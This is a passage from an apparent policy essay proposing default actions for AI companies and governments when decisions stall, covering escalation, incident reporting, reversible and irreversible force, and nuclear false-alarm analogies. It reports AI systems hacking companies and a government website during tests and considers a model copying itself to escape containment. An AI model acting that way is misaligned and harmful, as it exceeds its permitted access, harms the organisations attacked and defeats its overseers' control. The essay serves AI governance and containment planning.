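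**Withdrawal** is the most disputed of the five, as the arguments over Fable 5 showed. Sending risky requests to an older model gives the company time if the older model lacks the dangerous ability. The company could then give one named executive 72 hours to decide alone. If harm is already spreading, it should withdraw the model first and debate the decision afterwards.

### Telling someone

Escalation costs much less than any of these. If telling the board uses $100,000 of people's time and each day of the stall carries a risk of $20 million, escalation is worthwhile when its chance of ending the stall a day sooner is more than 1 in 200. It also leaves every other option open.

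People still put off escalating. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A default can remove the awkward choice of whether to escalate. If the committee misses its deadline, a short notice could go automatically to the board's safety committee, listing the question, the votes and what is still running. No member should be able to block the notice, though any member could add a comment.

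Informing a government needs more care, because a notice can leak trade secrets or reveal an unfixed flaw. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes that AI rules should impose little burden if the feared risk proves unlikely and should be hard to misuse. It recommends mandatory incident reporting and points to the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026 that would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those from internal use. A narrow report like this meets both criteria fairly well, but it could still fail if companies sent so many trivial reports that officials stopped reading them.

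Wilkinson and colleagues compare the channels they recommend between rival governments to the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A message on such a line could be a lie, or could reveal the sender's weaknesses to a rival. But silence is also dangerous if the other side has already noticed the attack and is guessing who launched it.

### Using force

Force can mean blocking an agent's network access for an hour, which an engineer can reverse, or bombing a data centre. Because a bombing can't be undone, keeping options open is a reason to hold back from it.

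Nuclear commanders have had to make this choice on bad information. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably fooled the satellites.

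How strongly a leader should prefer holding fire depends on whether the country could still respond later. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is real, *N* the harm from firing in response to a false warning, and *R* what the country loses by waiting if the warning is real. Waiting is better while *q* is below *N*/(*N* + *R*). If *N* is 100 and *R* is only 5, because submarines would survive the attack, a leader should wait unless the warning is more than 95% likely to be real. If waiting would lose everything, so that *R* is also 100, the threshold falls to 50%.

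Critics of waiting think *R* is larger than supporters admit. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos whose positions Russia knows, and a Russian missile could reach them in about half an hour. A promise not to launch until after being hit might also tempt an attacker. The former defence secretary William Perry argued that the submarines were deterrent enough and that launching on a warning risked starting a war by accident. American guidance in 2013 sought to reduce the role of launching under attack but kept the ability to do it. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was another way to make waiting safer.

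An AI company facing a possible escape may be in a similar position to a nuclear-armed country without submarines, which could lose its ability to retaliate if it waits. If the model copies itself elsewhere, the company could lose its only chance to contain it. That is a strong reason to cut off access on a doubtful alert, since the company can restore access if the alert was false. It isn't a good reason to attack somebody else's computers, because it may also be unclear who the attacker is. KTVU reports that when AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce saw tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but did "not confidently attribute" the attempts to OpenAI.

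In *TIME* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban on large training runs. A credible threat might prevent cheating, but acting on a mistaken report might start a war. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define triggers for action beforehand. When the action is force that nobody can undo, a trigger should prompt a meeting of the decision-makers, who then decide whether to use it.

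### Candidate defaults

The time limits below are judgements, and a company or government should test them in rehearsals. "Disputed" marks the entries where informed people could reasonably choose the opposite default.

| Choice | Default if the decision stalls | Time limit | Who may override | What would reverse the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a run | Don't start | Executives answer within 7 days, and silence still means no | Executives who give written reasons | A reliable automatic stop before the model could do harm |
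| Continue a run with tools | Stop at a checkpoint | 30 minutes after a serious alert, otherwise the end of the day | A safety lead who didn't launch the run | Stalls that prove short and unrelated to danger |
| Continue a run without outside access (disputed) | Continue to the next checkpoint, then stop | 24 hours at most | The safety lead or the board's safety committee | Any sign that the isolation has failed |
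| Begin internal use | Allow only a small pilot | 14 days, then access ends | The safety lead, after a review | Pilot work that needs access to critical systems |
| Release a hosted model (disputed) | Don't release | A reasoned answer within 30 days | The board's safety committee | Strong evidence that the model prevents a worse harm and that withdrawal would work |
| Publish a model's files | Don't publish | None | The full board, after outside tests | Equally dangerous files that are already public |
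| Withdraw a model in use (disputed) | Keep it, but send risky requests to an older model | 72 hours, then one named executive decides | The board's safety committee | Harm that is spreading or irreversible |
| Inform a higher authority | Send a short notice automatically | At the missed deadline inside the company, 72 hours for a serious incident outside it | Nobody may block it | A notice that would expose an unfixed flaw, which should go to fewer people |
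| Use force that can be undone | Cut off access | 30 minutes after a serious alert, with a review every 24 hours | The security and safety leads together | People whose safety depends on the system |
| Use force that can't be undone (disputed) | Hold back | None | Elected leaders, within the law | Strong evidence of an attack, when waiting would remove the only means of stopping it |
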